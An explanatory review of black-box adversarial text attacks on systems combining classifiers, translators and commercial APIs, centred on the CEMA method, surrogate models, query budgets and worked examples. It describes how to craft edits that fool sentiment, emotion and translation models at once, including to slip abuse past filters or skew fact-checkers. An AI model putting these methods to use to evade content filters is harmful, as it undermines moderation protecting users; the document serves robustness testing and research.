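# Black-box adversarial attacks on text systems that combine classifiers, translators and commercial APIs

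## Combined text systems and the attacker who can only query them

In a black-box adversarial attack on a text system, the attacker slightly changes the input to try to make the system give wrong answers. The attacker can send texts and read the results but cannot inspect the models. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks on one model at a time, for example a sentiment classifier or a translator. Many working systems run several models on the same text. Attacking one model in one of these systems may achieve little, because the others still give correct answers that contradict the wrong one.

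When a customer reviews a product in English, an online shop's software might send the review to three models. A sentiment classifier labels it positive, neutral or negative, and an emotion classifier picks a label such as joy or anger. A translation API, a service the shop rents from a cloud company, translates it into French for support staff in Lyon. Together, these models form a combined system, which is a text system made of several models that handle different tasks. To mislead the shop thoroughly, an attacker needs a single version of the review that all three models get wrong. The literature calls the target of an attack, whether one model or the whole combination, the victim model.

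### Parallel and sequential layouts

The shop's system is parallel, meaning that every model receives the same input text. If x is the review and N is the number of tasks, the whole system is f(x) = (y1, ..., yN), where yi is the output of the i-th model. No model's output feeds into another model, so the attacker's edit reaches each one exactly as typed, and a mistake in the emotion label does not affect the translation.

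In a sequential system, each model's output is the next model's input, so that f(x) = fN(...f1(x)). Suppose the review is in Spanish, and the shop translates it into English before running the sentiment classifier. The attacker's edit must then pass through the translator, which may remove it (a misspelt Spanish word can come back as a correctly spelt English one) or make it worse. The attacker may also see only the final result. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) study fact-checking systems that retrieve evidence and then compare a claim with it, and they point out that the attacker cannot tell which stage failed. The formula simplifies such systems, since the comparison stage needs the original claim as well as the evidence. Many real systems will mix the two layouts.

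The best-known experiments on "multi-task" text attacks used systems whose components worked side by side on the same text, although people often describe multi-model text systems as chains or pipelines. *Multi-task Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Model with Few-shot Queries* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack called CEMA (Cluster and Ensemble Multi-task Text Adversarial Attack) and reports tests on three main victim systems. Two of these each combined a sentiment classifier, an emotion classifier and a translation model. The third consisted of two commercial translation services, Baidu Translate and Ali Translate.

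Wang, Xiao and colleagues simulated multi-task learning by combining separate models that others had already trained. Multi-task learning normally means training related tasks together so that they share internal features, and an attacker who corrupts those features may be able to break every task at once. Separate models have no shared layer to attack, so any joint failure must have another cause.

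The same study also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 with a single prompt that asked each to translate a text into French and Chinese and to pick one of six emotions for it. Each model writes its three outputs in sequence, so earlier outputs can influence later ones, although from the outside it looks like a parallel system.

### Small changes that keep the meaning

An adversarial text is a text that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong or different output, while its meaning is meant to stay the same. In *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) set two conditions on a changed text X_adv. The victim model's answer must change (F(X_adv) ≠ F(X)), and the difference d that a reader would perceive must stay within a limit σ that the experimenter sets (d ≤ σ). In other words, people should not be able to tell the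 changed text from an ordinary one, and should still answer correctly themselves.

Images are fairly easy to change without anyone noticing, because a program can adjust every pixel by a tiny amount. Text has no such tiny steps, because any edit changes at least one whole symbol. Even a very short edit can reverse the meaning. Adding "not" before "happy" changes the sentiment, so a classifier that changes its label is right to do so.

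Attackers make their changes at three levels. Take an invented review that runs "The blender is excellent and the staff were helpful."

A character edit gives "The blender is excelent and the staff were helpful." A person would see a typo, but a model that splits words into fragments may receive quite different fragments than it would for "excellent".

A word substitution gives "The blender is terrific and the staff were helpful." The meaning is the same, but the model now receives a different word, which has its own associations in the training data.

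A sentence rewrite gives "I can't fault the blender, and nobody could have been more helpful than the staff," which is still praise but uses negative phrasing. An attacker would have to try these examples on a particular model to find out whether any of them fool it.

Researchers usually measure character edits by the number of editing operations that turn one string into the other (the Levenshtein distance), and word substitutions by the share of words changed. Cosine similarity is a common measure that also suits rewrites. A language model turns both texts into vectors, or lists of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between the vectors is used to estimate how close the texts are in meaning. CEMA requires a similarity of at least 0.8. All of these measures are proxies, and a text can pass them and still look odd. Wang, Bao and colleagues found that both people and software could easily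 identify most existing adversarial texts as unnatural, and that attack success rates fell sharply when the texts had to look normal to an anomaly detector.

Character edits, such as typos, have a similar weakness. Wang, Xiao and colleagues note that human readers and review systems catch them easily, which is why most attacks on translators replace whole words. CEMA nonetheless uses both kinds of change, so testers should look at the successful texts as well as the success rate.

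### What a query returns

How hard it is to find such a text depends on what the attacker can see. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model completely and can compute gradients, which measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output and in which direction. Gradients are nearly a list of the words worth changing. A black-box attacker has only the interface that ordinary customers use. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge and may, for instance, know a model's architecture but not its weights.

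Some black-box interfaces return probabilities along with the answer, and NIST calls attacks that use them score-based. Others return only the final answer, known as a hard label, and attacks that rely on it are decision-based. Probabilities give the attacker much more information. Suppose the sentiment classifier rates a review 0.95 positive, and changing one word lowers the figure to 0.70. The label is still "positive", so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell this change from a useless one, but an attacker who sees the probability knows the change helped and can build on it.

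The shop's three components, and a language model that might replace them, differ in how much information they return. A commercial sentiment classifier can return detailed scores. Amazon's AWS documentation shows a response with the label "positive" and a score for each of four classes: about 0.95 for positive, 0.03 for mixed, 0.01 for neutral and just under 0.01 for negative. For translation, Google Cloud's *TranslateTextResponse* includes the translated text, the model, the detected language and the glossary settings, but no confidence score. That counts as hard-label output, though a translated sentence carries much more information than a one-word label. An attacker can compare the translations before and after an edit and see which words changed.

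OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes a language-model setting that returns the log probability of every output token (a word or a piece of one) together with a few likely alternatives. But according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for settings differs from model to model, particularly among the newer reasoning models. *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that prompted models do not always keep to the list of labels in the prompt. Given six emotions including "Joy", a model may answer "Happy". An attack that checks for a change from one fixed label to another therefore has trouble recognising when it has succeeded.

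In a combined system the attacker has to plan for the least informative component, because a score-based method that does well against the classifier won't work on a translator that returns no scores. The operator can also withhold scores. If the shop's software receives four scores and passes on one word, an outsider sees only that word. Hard labels are therefore the sensible default for a robustness test, with scores as a second condition, easier for the attacker, if the real interface exposes them.

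### Substitute models and transfer

The obvious attack for someone who can only query a system is trial and error: change a word, send the text, keep the change if it helped, and repeat. *SEP-Attack* (2026) argues that such methods often succeed but need more queries to the victim system than an attacker can easily make in practice. An attacker can reduce these queries by doing most of the trial and error away from the victim.

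A substitute model, which some papers call a "surrogate", is a model that the attacker trains and attacks locally in place of the victim. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) gave the first practical demonstration against remotely hosted models, using image classifiers. They started with a very small set of inputs; for handwritten digits, ten images of each digit were enough. They sent these to the hosted model and trained a local network on the images and the labels it returned. Then they generated new inputs in the directions in which the local network's output changed fastest, asked the hosted model to label those too, and trained again. They wanted to approximate the victim's decision boundaries, where its answer switches from one class to another, more than to achieve high overall accuracy. They had the local network's gradients,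 so they could run white-box attacks on it without querying the victim. Models hosted by MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84.24%, 96.19% and 88.94% of the altered images, respectively. These figures are for images, where small changes are easy to make, and should not be expected to carry over to text.

These attacks rely on transfer, in which an adversarial text made for one model also works on another. Transfer happens often enough to be useful, and NIST cites several papers that attribute it to different models learning intersecting decision boundaries. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) distinguishes transfer between models trained on the same data, between different techniques (from a support vector machine to a neural network, for example), and between models that perform different tasks. Its example of transfer between tasks comes from computer vision.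 *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression could substitute for every technique in the study except decision trees, provided that the substitute solved the same classification problem as the victim. A combined system doesn't meet that condition, because it has no single problem for the substitute to solve. CEMA tries to get around this by training one classifier on the outputs of all the tasks together, but this isn't guaranteed to work, because a text that crosses a classifier's decision boundary may still be translated correctly.

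### Attackers, harm and the query budget

The people with a motive to attack are those who write texts and care how software classifies them. At the shop, that could be a customer who wants abuse to reach the staff without triggering a filter, or a rival who posts damaging reviews that the software labels as praise, so that nobody answers them. Bethany and colleagues describe a disinformation actor who submits a claim known to be false and wants the verdict "true", and a propagandist who wants a true claim judged "false".

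A wrong sentiment label alone does limited damage, because the employee in Lyon who reads the French text can see that the label does not fit. If the translation of the same review also fails, the employee can no longer use it to check the label. A complaint about a blender that gives electric shocks could arrive marked positive, in French that mentions no shocks. This is the reason to track the joint success rate as well as the failures of each task. The joint success rate is the share of attacked texts for which a single adversarial version makes every task fail.

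There is little evidence that attackers outside research use such elaborate methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers selected 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or blurring images, without optimisation. Researchers have also evaded ProofPoint's email protection using a locally trained substitute model, but NIST lists this as a demonstration rather than an attack in the wild.

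The attacker must also be able to see some output. A reviewer normally cannot see the shop's sentiment label. But anyone can buy access to the translation service, so an attacker can open an account and query it as a customer, and the shop cannot monitor those queries. A tester should ask who can access each component directly.

Attackers have practical reasons to limit their queries, whatever system they target. Bethany and colleagues cite rate limits and per-call fees, and allow their attacker 10 queries per claim. Wang, Liang and colleagues cite limited resources and the risk of detection. Papernot and colleagues warned in 2016 that making many queries makes an attacker easy to spot. Work on single classifiers has also moved toward using fewer queries. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares hard-label methods under a limited query budget, and NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically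 need fewer than 1,000 queries.

Query budgets are hard to compare because authors count them differently. CEMA's budget of 100 queries is a total, used to collect the outputs on which it trains its substitutes. The attack then prepares adversarial versions of all 2,210 texts in one of its test sets without querying the victim again. A limit of 10 queries per text would allow 22,100 queries for the same set. However, CEMA's count leaves out sending the finished texts, which an operator's logs would record like any other traffic. All of these budgets are assumptions about what a live service would tolerate, so a tester who knows the system's real rate limits and alarm thresholds should use those instead.

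## Why attacks made for one task fall short on several

A single-task method relies on one output, both to choose which words to change and to decide when to stop. If an attacker runs such a method on one component of the shop's system, the resulting text will fool the other two only by luck.

### Ranking words by a classifier's confidence

The most common black-box attacks on classifiers need the classifier's output probabilities. Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021), in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, divide these attacks into two steps. The attacker first deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text, and notes how far the classifier's confidence in its original label falls. A large fall marks an important word. The attacker then tries synonyms for the most important word. If one changes the label, the search ends and that version is the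 adversarial text. Otherwise the attacker keeps the synonym that lowered the confidence most and moves on to the next most important word.

TextBugger and BAE are variations on this. According to *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023), TextBugger scores whole sentences as well as words by removing them. BAE takes its replacements from BERT instead of a list of synonyms. BERT is a language model that can fill in a missing word from the words around it. Its suggestions fit the sentence but may not keep its meaning, since "awful" fits almost anywhere that "excellent" does.

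An attacker who can see inside the model can use gradients instead of deletions. FD and HotFlip are two such white-box methods. Wang, Xiao and colleagues describe HotFlip as replacing key words in order of importance, while Maheshwary and colleagues describe it as flipping single characters using gradients. An attacker could run either method on a local substitute, but not on the shop's hosted models.

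When the attack must also disrupt a French translation, its ranking shows which words matter to the sentiment label but not which words the translator handles badly. The search also ends as soon as the label changes, even if the French is still perfect. The translator returns no scores that the attack could use to build a second ranking.

Losing the word ranking would make an attack less effective, though perhaps by less than one might expect. When Maheshwary and colleagues put the words in random order, their attack on a BERT classifier of film reviews still succeeded 90.5% of the time, against 96.4% with the full ranking, but it changed 13.3% of the words instead of 7.5%. A good ranking mostly reduces the number of edits. Ranking words by sentiment may be little better than random order for attacking the translation.

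### Searching with hard labels

Some attacks need only the final label. In HQA-Attack, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, the attacker first replaces nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the label changes. This badly damages the text, so the attacker then puts original words back one at a time, each time choosing the word that brings the text closest in meaning to the original while the label stays wrong. When no more words can go back, the attacker looks for closer synonyms for those that are still changed.

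On short film reviews, with a small convolutional network as the victim, the repair reduced the share of changed words from 39.2% at the random start to 11.2% in the finished texts. It also raised average similarity to the original from 18.2% to 75.1%.

LeapAttack also begins with random replacements. It then moves the text towards the classifier's decision boundary, estimates a gradient there from sampled changes, and uses the estimate to pick better words.

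HQA-Attack's weak point against a combined system is its repair step. A text with two-fifths of its words replaced may well translate into bad French, but each time the attacker restores a word, it checks only whether the sentiment label is still wrong. It may therefore restore the words whose absence spoiled the translation. LeapAttack has a similar problem, since a gradient estimated at the classifier's boundary need not lead towards a bad French translation.

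The attacker could require every task to stay wrong during the repair, but that makes the search harder. Let A1 be the set of texts that fool the classifier and A2 the set that fool the translator. A joint attack needs a text in both sets. Any such text is at least as far from the original as the nearest text in each set, so a joint attack needs at least as much change as the harder of the two tasks does alone, and often more. There may be no such text within the similarity limit.

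Tasks also differ in what counts as a failure. HQA-Attack tests only whether the output has changed, which makes sense for a label. But a translation changes after almost any edit. If the attacker replaces "excellent" with "terrific", the French may use a different adjective and still be correct, so the attacker needs to measure how bad the translation has become.

### Attacks on translators

The usual measure is BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a reference translation and gives a score from 0 to 1. Attackers want it low. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *TransFool*, combine three quantities in the objective that their attack minimises:

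L_Adv + αL_Sim + βL_LM

L_Adv falls as the correct translation becomes less likely. L_Sim is small when the new words are close in meaning to the old ones, and L_LM is small when the sentence is fluent according to a language model. The constants α and β set the weights of similarity and fluency.

At each step, the attacker uses the gradient of this sum to adjust the vectors that represent the words. The new vectors usually fall between those of real words, so the attacker replaces each with the vector of the nearest word in the vocabulary, which is often the original word. The search stops when the translation's BLEU score falls to 40% of its starting value or less, or after 500 steps.

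This requires access to the translator's weights. When the weights are hidden, Sadrizadeh and colleagues compute gradients on a second translator and query the victim only to check the BLEU score. Their attack needed 23 to 36 queries per sentence on average, while WSLS, an earlier word-replacement attack, needed 1,262 to 1,782.

One of their examples shows how little such an edit may matter to other tasks. The original sentence describes Oregon as the most eager participant in a large experiment, for which it is enlisting 5,000 drivers. The attack replaced "Oregon" with "Quebec". The French then lost the eagerness and the enlisting, and merely stated that Quebec had 5,000 drivers and was part of the experiment. A sentiment classifier has little reason to treat the two place names differently. (The edit also makes the sentence about a different place, which is a poor fit with the idea of keeping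 the meaning.)

Morpheus, another attack on translators, changes the inflections of words, such as "helps" to "helped" or "blender" to "blenders". The attacker can keep whichever form hurts the translation most, but the opinion in a review seldom depends on a tense or a plural. Both attacks select edits by their effect on the translation, and the search can end without the attacker checking the sentiment label.

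### A review in which the best edits differ

Suppose the shop has only a sentiment classifier and a French translator, and a customer writes, "The jug is sturdy and the staff were excellent." The classifier labels the message positive if it scores at least 0.50. A bilingual reader rates the translation out of 10, and the support staff can't use anything below 5. The figures are invented.

| Edit | Positive score | Label | Mark for the French |
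|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | positive | 10 |
| "excellent" → "outstanding" | 0.31 | neutral | 9 |
| "jug" → "pitcher" | 0.93 | positive | 2 |
| "sturdy" → "stout" | 0.47 | neutral | 4 |

An attack on the classifier replaces "excellent" and stops once the label turns neutral, even though the French translation is still good. An attack on the translator replaces "jug" with "pitcher", which the translator takes to mean a baseball player, and stops there while the classifier still labels the text positive.

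The third edit causes errors in both tasks, since the French translation now describes the jug as corpulent. Neither attack would find this edit, because "sturdy" is the second-best word to change for each task and both searches end before reaching it.

The attacker might combine the two successful edits, but this changes two of the nine words and uses up more of the similarity limit. It may also fail, because a word's effect on a model depends on its context. With "pitcher" in the sentence, "outstanding" might no longer be enough to change the label.

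Trying every version of the text isn't practical either. Maheshwary and colleagues give the number of possible versions as (T + 1)^W for a text of W words with T substitutes each. With five substitutes per word, this nine-word review has 6^9 versions, or about ten million. The attacker needs a score that measures progress on both tasks at once.

### Adding up different kinds of output

For several models that do the same kind of job, there is a standard answer. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes an attack on a group of image models that adds their losses together:

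l(x) = w1·l1(x) + w2·l2(x) + ... + wN·lN(x)

A loss is a number that grows as a model's answer gets further from the correct one. The weights w keep a model with large gradients from outweighing the rest.

Text attacks on groups of models have also relied on comparable outputs. *SEP-Attack* describes two such attacks, HAWR and Ensemble. HAWR derives word-replacement rules from changes in log-likelihood across several text classifiers. Ensemble applies TextFooler, a word-ranking attack, to a group of models. In both, the attacker can track the fall in a label's probability.

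The shop's full system returns a sentiment label, an emotion label and a French sentence. Without probabilities, the attacker could still compute a combined score by adding one point for each changed label and 1 − BLEU for the translation. But the translation score changes with nearly every edit, while the label points stay at zero until a label flips, so the search will tend to degrade the translation without changing the labels.

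A high total can also hide a task that still works. For example, a score of 1.9 out of 3 might mean one changed label, a ruined translation and an emotion label that is still correct. The attacker could instead score each text by its least damaged task. A high score would then mean that every task was damaged, but the attacker would have even less guidance during the search, because the score would stay at zero until both labels had changed.

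Probabilities would help guide the search, but Liu, Xu and colleagues argue that most real APIs don't return them. Amazon's sentiment service is an exception.

The best attack method may also differ from one component to the next. In *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), whose attack combines several existing methods, either BERT-ATTACK or a genetic algorithm gave the best results, depending on the task and the victim model.

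### The cost in queries

Methods that search each text separately need many queries even with one task. Deleting each word in turn takes one query per word before the attacker tries any synonyms. Maheshwary and colleagues report that TextFooler needed about 1,130 queries per text on film reviews averaging 215 words, and about 810 on restaurant reviews. Genetic and particle swarm searches, which both work on many versions of a text at once, needed about 7,900 and 81,000 queries per film review. At TextFooler's rate, attacking a thousand restaurant reviews would take about 810,000 queries.

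Running a separate attack on each of the shop's three components would multiply the work and produce three texts that each fool one model. A joint search avoids some of this work if one submission returns all three outputs. But it has to continue after it fools the first model, and an attacker who rents the components separately pays for every call.

Ways to save queries are often specific to a task too. Maheshwary and colleagues cut the number of queries by 75% on average by scoring all the words in one pass with a local attention model, which gives more weight to words that matter for its own prediction, and by grouping similar substitutions so that they could query one from each group. To attack a classifier of film reviews, they trained the attention model on restaurant reviews, which works because both are sentiment tasks. An attacker would probably need a different attention model for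 emotions, and another for French.

Hard-label attacks do not require fewer queries. Liu, Xu and colleagues allowed 1,000 queries per text in their main tests. For Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud, they allowed only 350 and attacked only 100 texts because service budgets were limited.

### Joint attacks on image models

Outside text, researchers had already used a single input to cause errors on several tasks, mostly by attacking features that the tasks share. A typical multi-task image model has one large network, the backbone B, which turns a picture x into a list of features. A small "head" Hi for each task i then computes that task's output, Hi(B(x)), from those features.

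Guo and colleagues proposed an attack of this general kind in 2020, called MTA (Multi-Task Adversarial Attack). *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning* (Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues, 2024) says that MTA uses a shared encoder to learn features common to the tasks, then runs gradient-based attacks through that encoder. The paper lists MTA as needing access to the backbone and every head, as well as correct labels for every task.

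Zhe and colleagues studied an attacker who wants to break one hidden task without disturbing the visible ones. The attacker has the model's backbone but can't see the hidden task's head and has no labels for that task. The attacker copies the model and trains the copy further on the visible tasks only, until it loses the features that the hidden task depends on, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The attacker then alters a picture slightly so that the original backbone produces features like those of the copy.

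On photographs of faces, this lowered smile-detection accuracy from 92.1% to 49.2%, while accuracy on the other tasks stayed high. Lipstick-detection accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 88.3%. A stronger version, which pushed the features further in the direction of forgetting, lowered it to 38.6%.

One of their comparisons is better evidence that a single change to shared features can harm many tasks at once. It used an older method called NRDM, which moves the backbone's features as far as possible from their normal values without aiming at any particular task. Accuracy fell on all five face tasks, from between 81% and 98% to between 56% and 74%.

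When models don't share a backbone, even full access may not be enough. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Task Gap*, attacked CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, together with DenseCLIP, a version that other researchers had adapted to detect objects. They first added the two losses and optimised them together. Detection performance fell by 100%, but caption retrieval fell by only 15.7%. (Another table in the same paper gives 0.0% for retrieval, so the exact figure is doubtful, but either way the joint attack largely failed on that task.)

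One proposed explanation for why single-task attacks fall short on several tasks is gradient conflict, which means that the change that hurts one model most points in a different direction from the change that hurts the other. For a small change δ, a task's loss changes by roughly g·δ, where g is its gradient. Suppose the two gradients are g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−3, 4). An attacker who adds the losses moves along the sum of the gradients, (−2, 4). Per unit of step size, the second loss rises by 22 but the first falls by 2, so the step makes the first model less likely to err. If the attacker gives the first loss four times the weight, the direction becomes (1, 4), and the losses rise by 1 and 13.

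Weights are one solution. Liu, Liang and colleagues instead attacked the detector first, using three-quarters of the allowed change, and then used the rest on CLIP. Detection fell by 78.8% and retrieval by 99.5%. When they kept the same division but attacked CLIP first, retrieval fell by only 14.5%.

None of this carries over easily to the shop. The attacker there has no gradients, so can't measure a conflict or work out weights to correct it. In the study of hidden tasks, the setting called black-box hides only the heads, and the attacker still has the whole backbone. Text edits also change whole symbols, so the attacker can't divide the allowed change between models as finely as with pixels.

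The shop's models may also have less in common than CLIP and DenseCLIP, which is derived from CLIP. Transfer can be weak even between models that do the same job. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a basic iterative attack fooled the image classifier it was built on 99.6% of the time, but a classifier of a different design only 7.5% of the time. More recent methods did much better but still lost much of their effect in transfer. Among the gradient-based methods compared that attacked the same source model, the best fooled the second classifier 46.3% of the time.

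Classifiers built on the same pre-trained model are an important exception. Zhe and colleagues point out that developers often start from a public model such as BERT and train only the task-specific heads. If the shop built both its sentiment and emotion classifiers this way from the same model, an attacker could download that model and attack the features the classifiers share. A tester should find out where each component came from before treating them as unrelated.

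### Whether anyone had done this for text before

Wang, Xiao and colleagues write that, as far as they know, there was "no related work" on multi-task adversarial attacks in text before CEMA. The multi-task attacks they list come from computer vision and facial authentication. But in their abstract they criticise "current multi-task adversarial text attacks" for needing shared internal features and many queries, and in describing their experiments they mention previous multi-task methods that work on white-box models with similar tasks. Both passages make the claim of no related work doubtful.

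CT-GAT is the most obvious earlier attempt. Its full title describes it as a "cross-task generative adversarial attack based on transferability". It appeared at EMNLP before CEMA was published at ACL 2025, so the idea that an adversarial text might transfer between language tasks was not new to CEMA. But cross-task transfer can mean that a method works on one task and then on another, with a different text each time. The shop's attacker needs the same text to work on all the tasks at once, which is a stricter requirement.

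In TransFool (2023), Sadrizadeh and colleagues made adversarial sentences with an English–German translator and used them against English–French translators, and also did the reverse. They believed they were the first to study this kind of transfer. Between 60.5% and 66.2% of the attacks succeeded, meaning that the BLEU score fell to less than half its original value. TransFool therefore showed that attacks can transfer between target languages, as they would need to against one of CEMA's main victim systems, which consists of two commercial translators with different target languages. However, it did not test whether the same sentence fooled both translators. The attacker checked the BLEU score only on the target translator, and the success rate counted failures there whether or not the sentence also fooled the first translator.

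There is better support for the narrower claim that CEMA, unlike these earlier methods, is designed to find one text that fools separate black-box classification and translation models with few queries.

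## Training one substitute classifier on the outputs of every task

An attacker normally trains a substitute model to copy the victim, and *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recommends choosing a substitute with a structure similar to the victim's. This suits a single classifier. But the shop's system includes a French translator, which an attacker could hardly imitate convincingly from a hundred example sentences. Even with a good imitation, the attacker would still need a way to combine the scores for different tasks.

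CEMA avoids both difficulties because it doesn't try to copy the victim. Wang, Xiao and colleagues use the victim's outputs to sort a small set of texts into two groups, then train a classifier to predict a text's group. The attacker edits a review until the predicted group changes, hoping that the edits also make the victim's sentiment label, emotion label and translation wrong.

### From 100 texts to two clusters

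To collect training data, the attacker first sends n auxiliary texts to the victim (n = 100 in the main experiments) and records the list of final outputs for each text x, f(x) = (y1, ..., yN), without probabilities. CEMA counts this as 100 queries, although an attacker who rents two translation services separately would have to make 200 calls.

Next, the attacker turns the texts and outputs into vectors with a pre-trained embedding model, e. The main experiments use mT5, a multilingual language model, so English reviews, Chinese translations and one-word labels such as "joy" can all go through the same model. The attacker then joins the vectors for each text end to end:

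E = [e(x), e(y1), ..., e(yN)]

If each vector contains d numbers, E contains (N + 1)d. For the shop's three tasks, that makes 4d.

A clustering algorithm splits the n long vectors into two groups of similar vectors, without a meaning assigned to either group in advance. Wang, Xiao and colleagues mainly use spectral clustering, which links similar items into a network and cuts it where the links are weakest. Each text's group number, 0 or 1, becomes its cluster label c.

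The last step is to train the substitute model s on pairs of texts and cluster labels, by minimising the average squared error:

L = (1/n) × [(c1 − s(x1))² + ... + (cn − s(xn))²]

The substitute takes only the text as input, not the victim's outputs, so the attacker can test edited versions of a review without querying the victim. They can attack the substitute with any ordinary method for classifiers, including those that need gradients or probabilities.

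The formula for E gives every task a vector of the same length, but the tasks do not have equal influence on the clusters. The squared distance between two texts x and x′ is a sum with one term for the texts and one for each task:

|E − E′|² = |e(x) − e(x′)|² + |e(y1) − e(y1′)|² + ... + |e(yN) − e(yN′)|²

Two reviews with the same sentiment label add nothing to the sentiment term, but their French translations almost always differ, in much the same ways as the English originals. A review's subject therefore counts twice, once in English and once in French, and may outweigh both labels.

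The substitute is a transformer network with 12 layers and 768 hidden units. Wang, Xiao and colleagues train it for five passes over the data in batches of 64, so 100 texts give only ten updates. Their training details omit the starting weights, but the network is presumably pre-trained, because ten updates would teach a randomly initialised network of this size very little. Their learning rate of 0.006 is 120 times the rate that TDOA uses for a network with the same number and size of layers. Each substitute took about four minutes to train on one graphics card, which seems long for ten updates. Anyone reproducing the attack should check that the substitute has learned to predict the clusters before relying on it.

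### Six reviews worked by hand

Suppose the shop has only a sentiment classifier and a French translator, and the embedding model returns a single number for any text, high for praise and low for complaint. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning. All the figures here are invented.

| Review | Sentiment label | Text | Label | French | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
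| The kettle is wonderful. | positive | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| I love this toaster. | positive | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The delivery was quick. | positive | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The kettle leaks. | negative | −0.6 | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| The toaster broke at once. | negative | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| The delivery took a month. | neutral | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0 |

The three numbers in each row form E. K-means, which is simpler than spectral clustering, assigns each text to the cluster with the nearest average. The averages are (0.77, 1.00, 0.73) for cluster 1 and (−0.57, −0.67, −0.60) for cluster 0. The last review is 1.85 from the cluster 1 average and 0.75 from the cluster 0 average, so k-means puts it in cluster 0 with the complaints, although the shop's classifier labeled it neutral.

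The attacker trains the substitute on the six reviews and their cluster labels. If the substitute then outputs 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 for the reviews, in the order of the table, the squared errors add up to 0.32 and L is about 0.05.

The attacker then changes the last review, which scores 0.4, to "The delivery took a full month." If the substitute's score rises to 0.55, the predicted cluster changes and the attack on the substitute succeeds. But the shop's classifier may still label the review neutral, and the French translation may still be good.

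The clusters could also have formed around the subject of the review instead of its sentiment. Suppose the embedding had a second number for subject, 0 for products and 3 for deliveries, in both the English and French vectors. K-means would put the two delivery reviews in one cluster and the four product reviews in the other. An attacker could cross that boundary by changing "delivery" to "shipment", a change that has little to do with sentiment.

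### The deep-level attack hypothesis

Wang, Xiao and colleagues call the cluster labels "deep-level" labels. Their deep-level attack hypothesis is that adversarial texts made on a substitute trained with these labels can transfer to many tasks. If x is the original and x̃ is the adversarial version, they write it as:

s(x) ≠ s(x̃) and f(x) ≠ f(x̃)

The condition f(x) ≠ f(x̃) is weak because f(x) is the whole list of outputs, so a change in any one output satisfies it. A joint attack would have to meet the condition separately for each task, and merely changing the translation would not be enough.

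The argument for the hypothesis is an analogy with pictures of birds and cats. One model predicts whether the animal is a mammal, another whether it can fly, and a third how many legs it has. An attacker trains a substitute to tell cats from birds, then alters a picture of a cat until the substitute misclassifies it. According to Wang, Xiao and colleagues, this can change the predictions of all three models, because species is more fundamental than the properties they predict.

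The analogy depends on choosing questions whose answers identify the species. In this set of pictures, a mammal must be a cat and a flying animal must be a bird, so every answer has to change when the species does. If a fourth model reported the animal's colour, its answer could stay "black" when the species changed, because cats and birds can both be black.

By the same reasoning, moving a text to another cluster is certain to change its sentiment label only if every text with that label belongs to the same cluster. The six reviews seem to meet this condition, but a seventh breaks it. Suppose the classifier also labels "The delivery took three days" neutral, and its three numbers are 0.2, 0.0 and 0.3. This review is 1.23 from the average of cluster 1 and 1.36 from that of cluster 0, so it joins the praise in cluster 1. Each cluster now has a neutral review, so a neutral text's label need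 not change when an edit moves it from one cluster to the other.

*No Query, No Access, Yet Dangerous* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of CEMA's five authors, acknowledges this problem. Its attack, VDBA (Victim Data-based Adversarial Attack), also trains a substitute on two clusters. The paper notes that neutral texts often end up in a broadly positive or negative cluster, and that the victim may still answer "neutral" after the text changes cluster. VDBA therefore splits each cluster again and trains further substitutes on the parts, so that a text near the boundary of one substitute may be a better target on another.

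Clusters and labels may agree, since the labels help form the clusters. An attacker or tester can check this without further queries by counting how many auxiliary texts with each label fall in each cluster. If "joy" appears only in cluster 1 and "anger" only in cluster 0, the substitute's boundary is at least relevant to those emotions. If "surprise" is evenly divided between the clusters, there is little reason to expect an attack on the clusters to change that label.

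Even perfect agreement would not show that a text that fools the substitute also fools the victim. If the victim handled an adversarial text properly, its outputs would be much the same as for the original, and the text would normally stay in its old cluster. So when the substitute predicts the other cluster, it has made a mistake, and the attack succeeds only if the victim's models also make mistakes on that text. In the analogy, the altered picture still shows a cat, and the mammal detector may still classify it correctly.

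Sentiment and emotion classifiers could plausibly make the same mistakes. Words like "excellent" probably affect the predictions of both classifiers and, if the clusters follow tone, those of the substitute too. Replacing such a word with one that all three models handle badly could make them all misclassify the text.

The case for translation is weaker, because an edit that changes the cluster will usually change the French but not necessarily make it worse. Unlike a sentiment classifier, a translator has no boundary between praise and complaint that an edit must cross to cause an error. The edit might damage the translation by misspelling a word or introducing a rare one, but it could do the same damage if the attacker had chosen it without using clusters.

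### Changing the clusters and embeddings

An ablation changes one part of a method and keeps the rest fixed to show how much that part contributes. CEMA's ablations use two datasets, SST5 (2,210 film reviews) and Emotion (2,000 Twitter messages).

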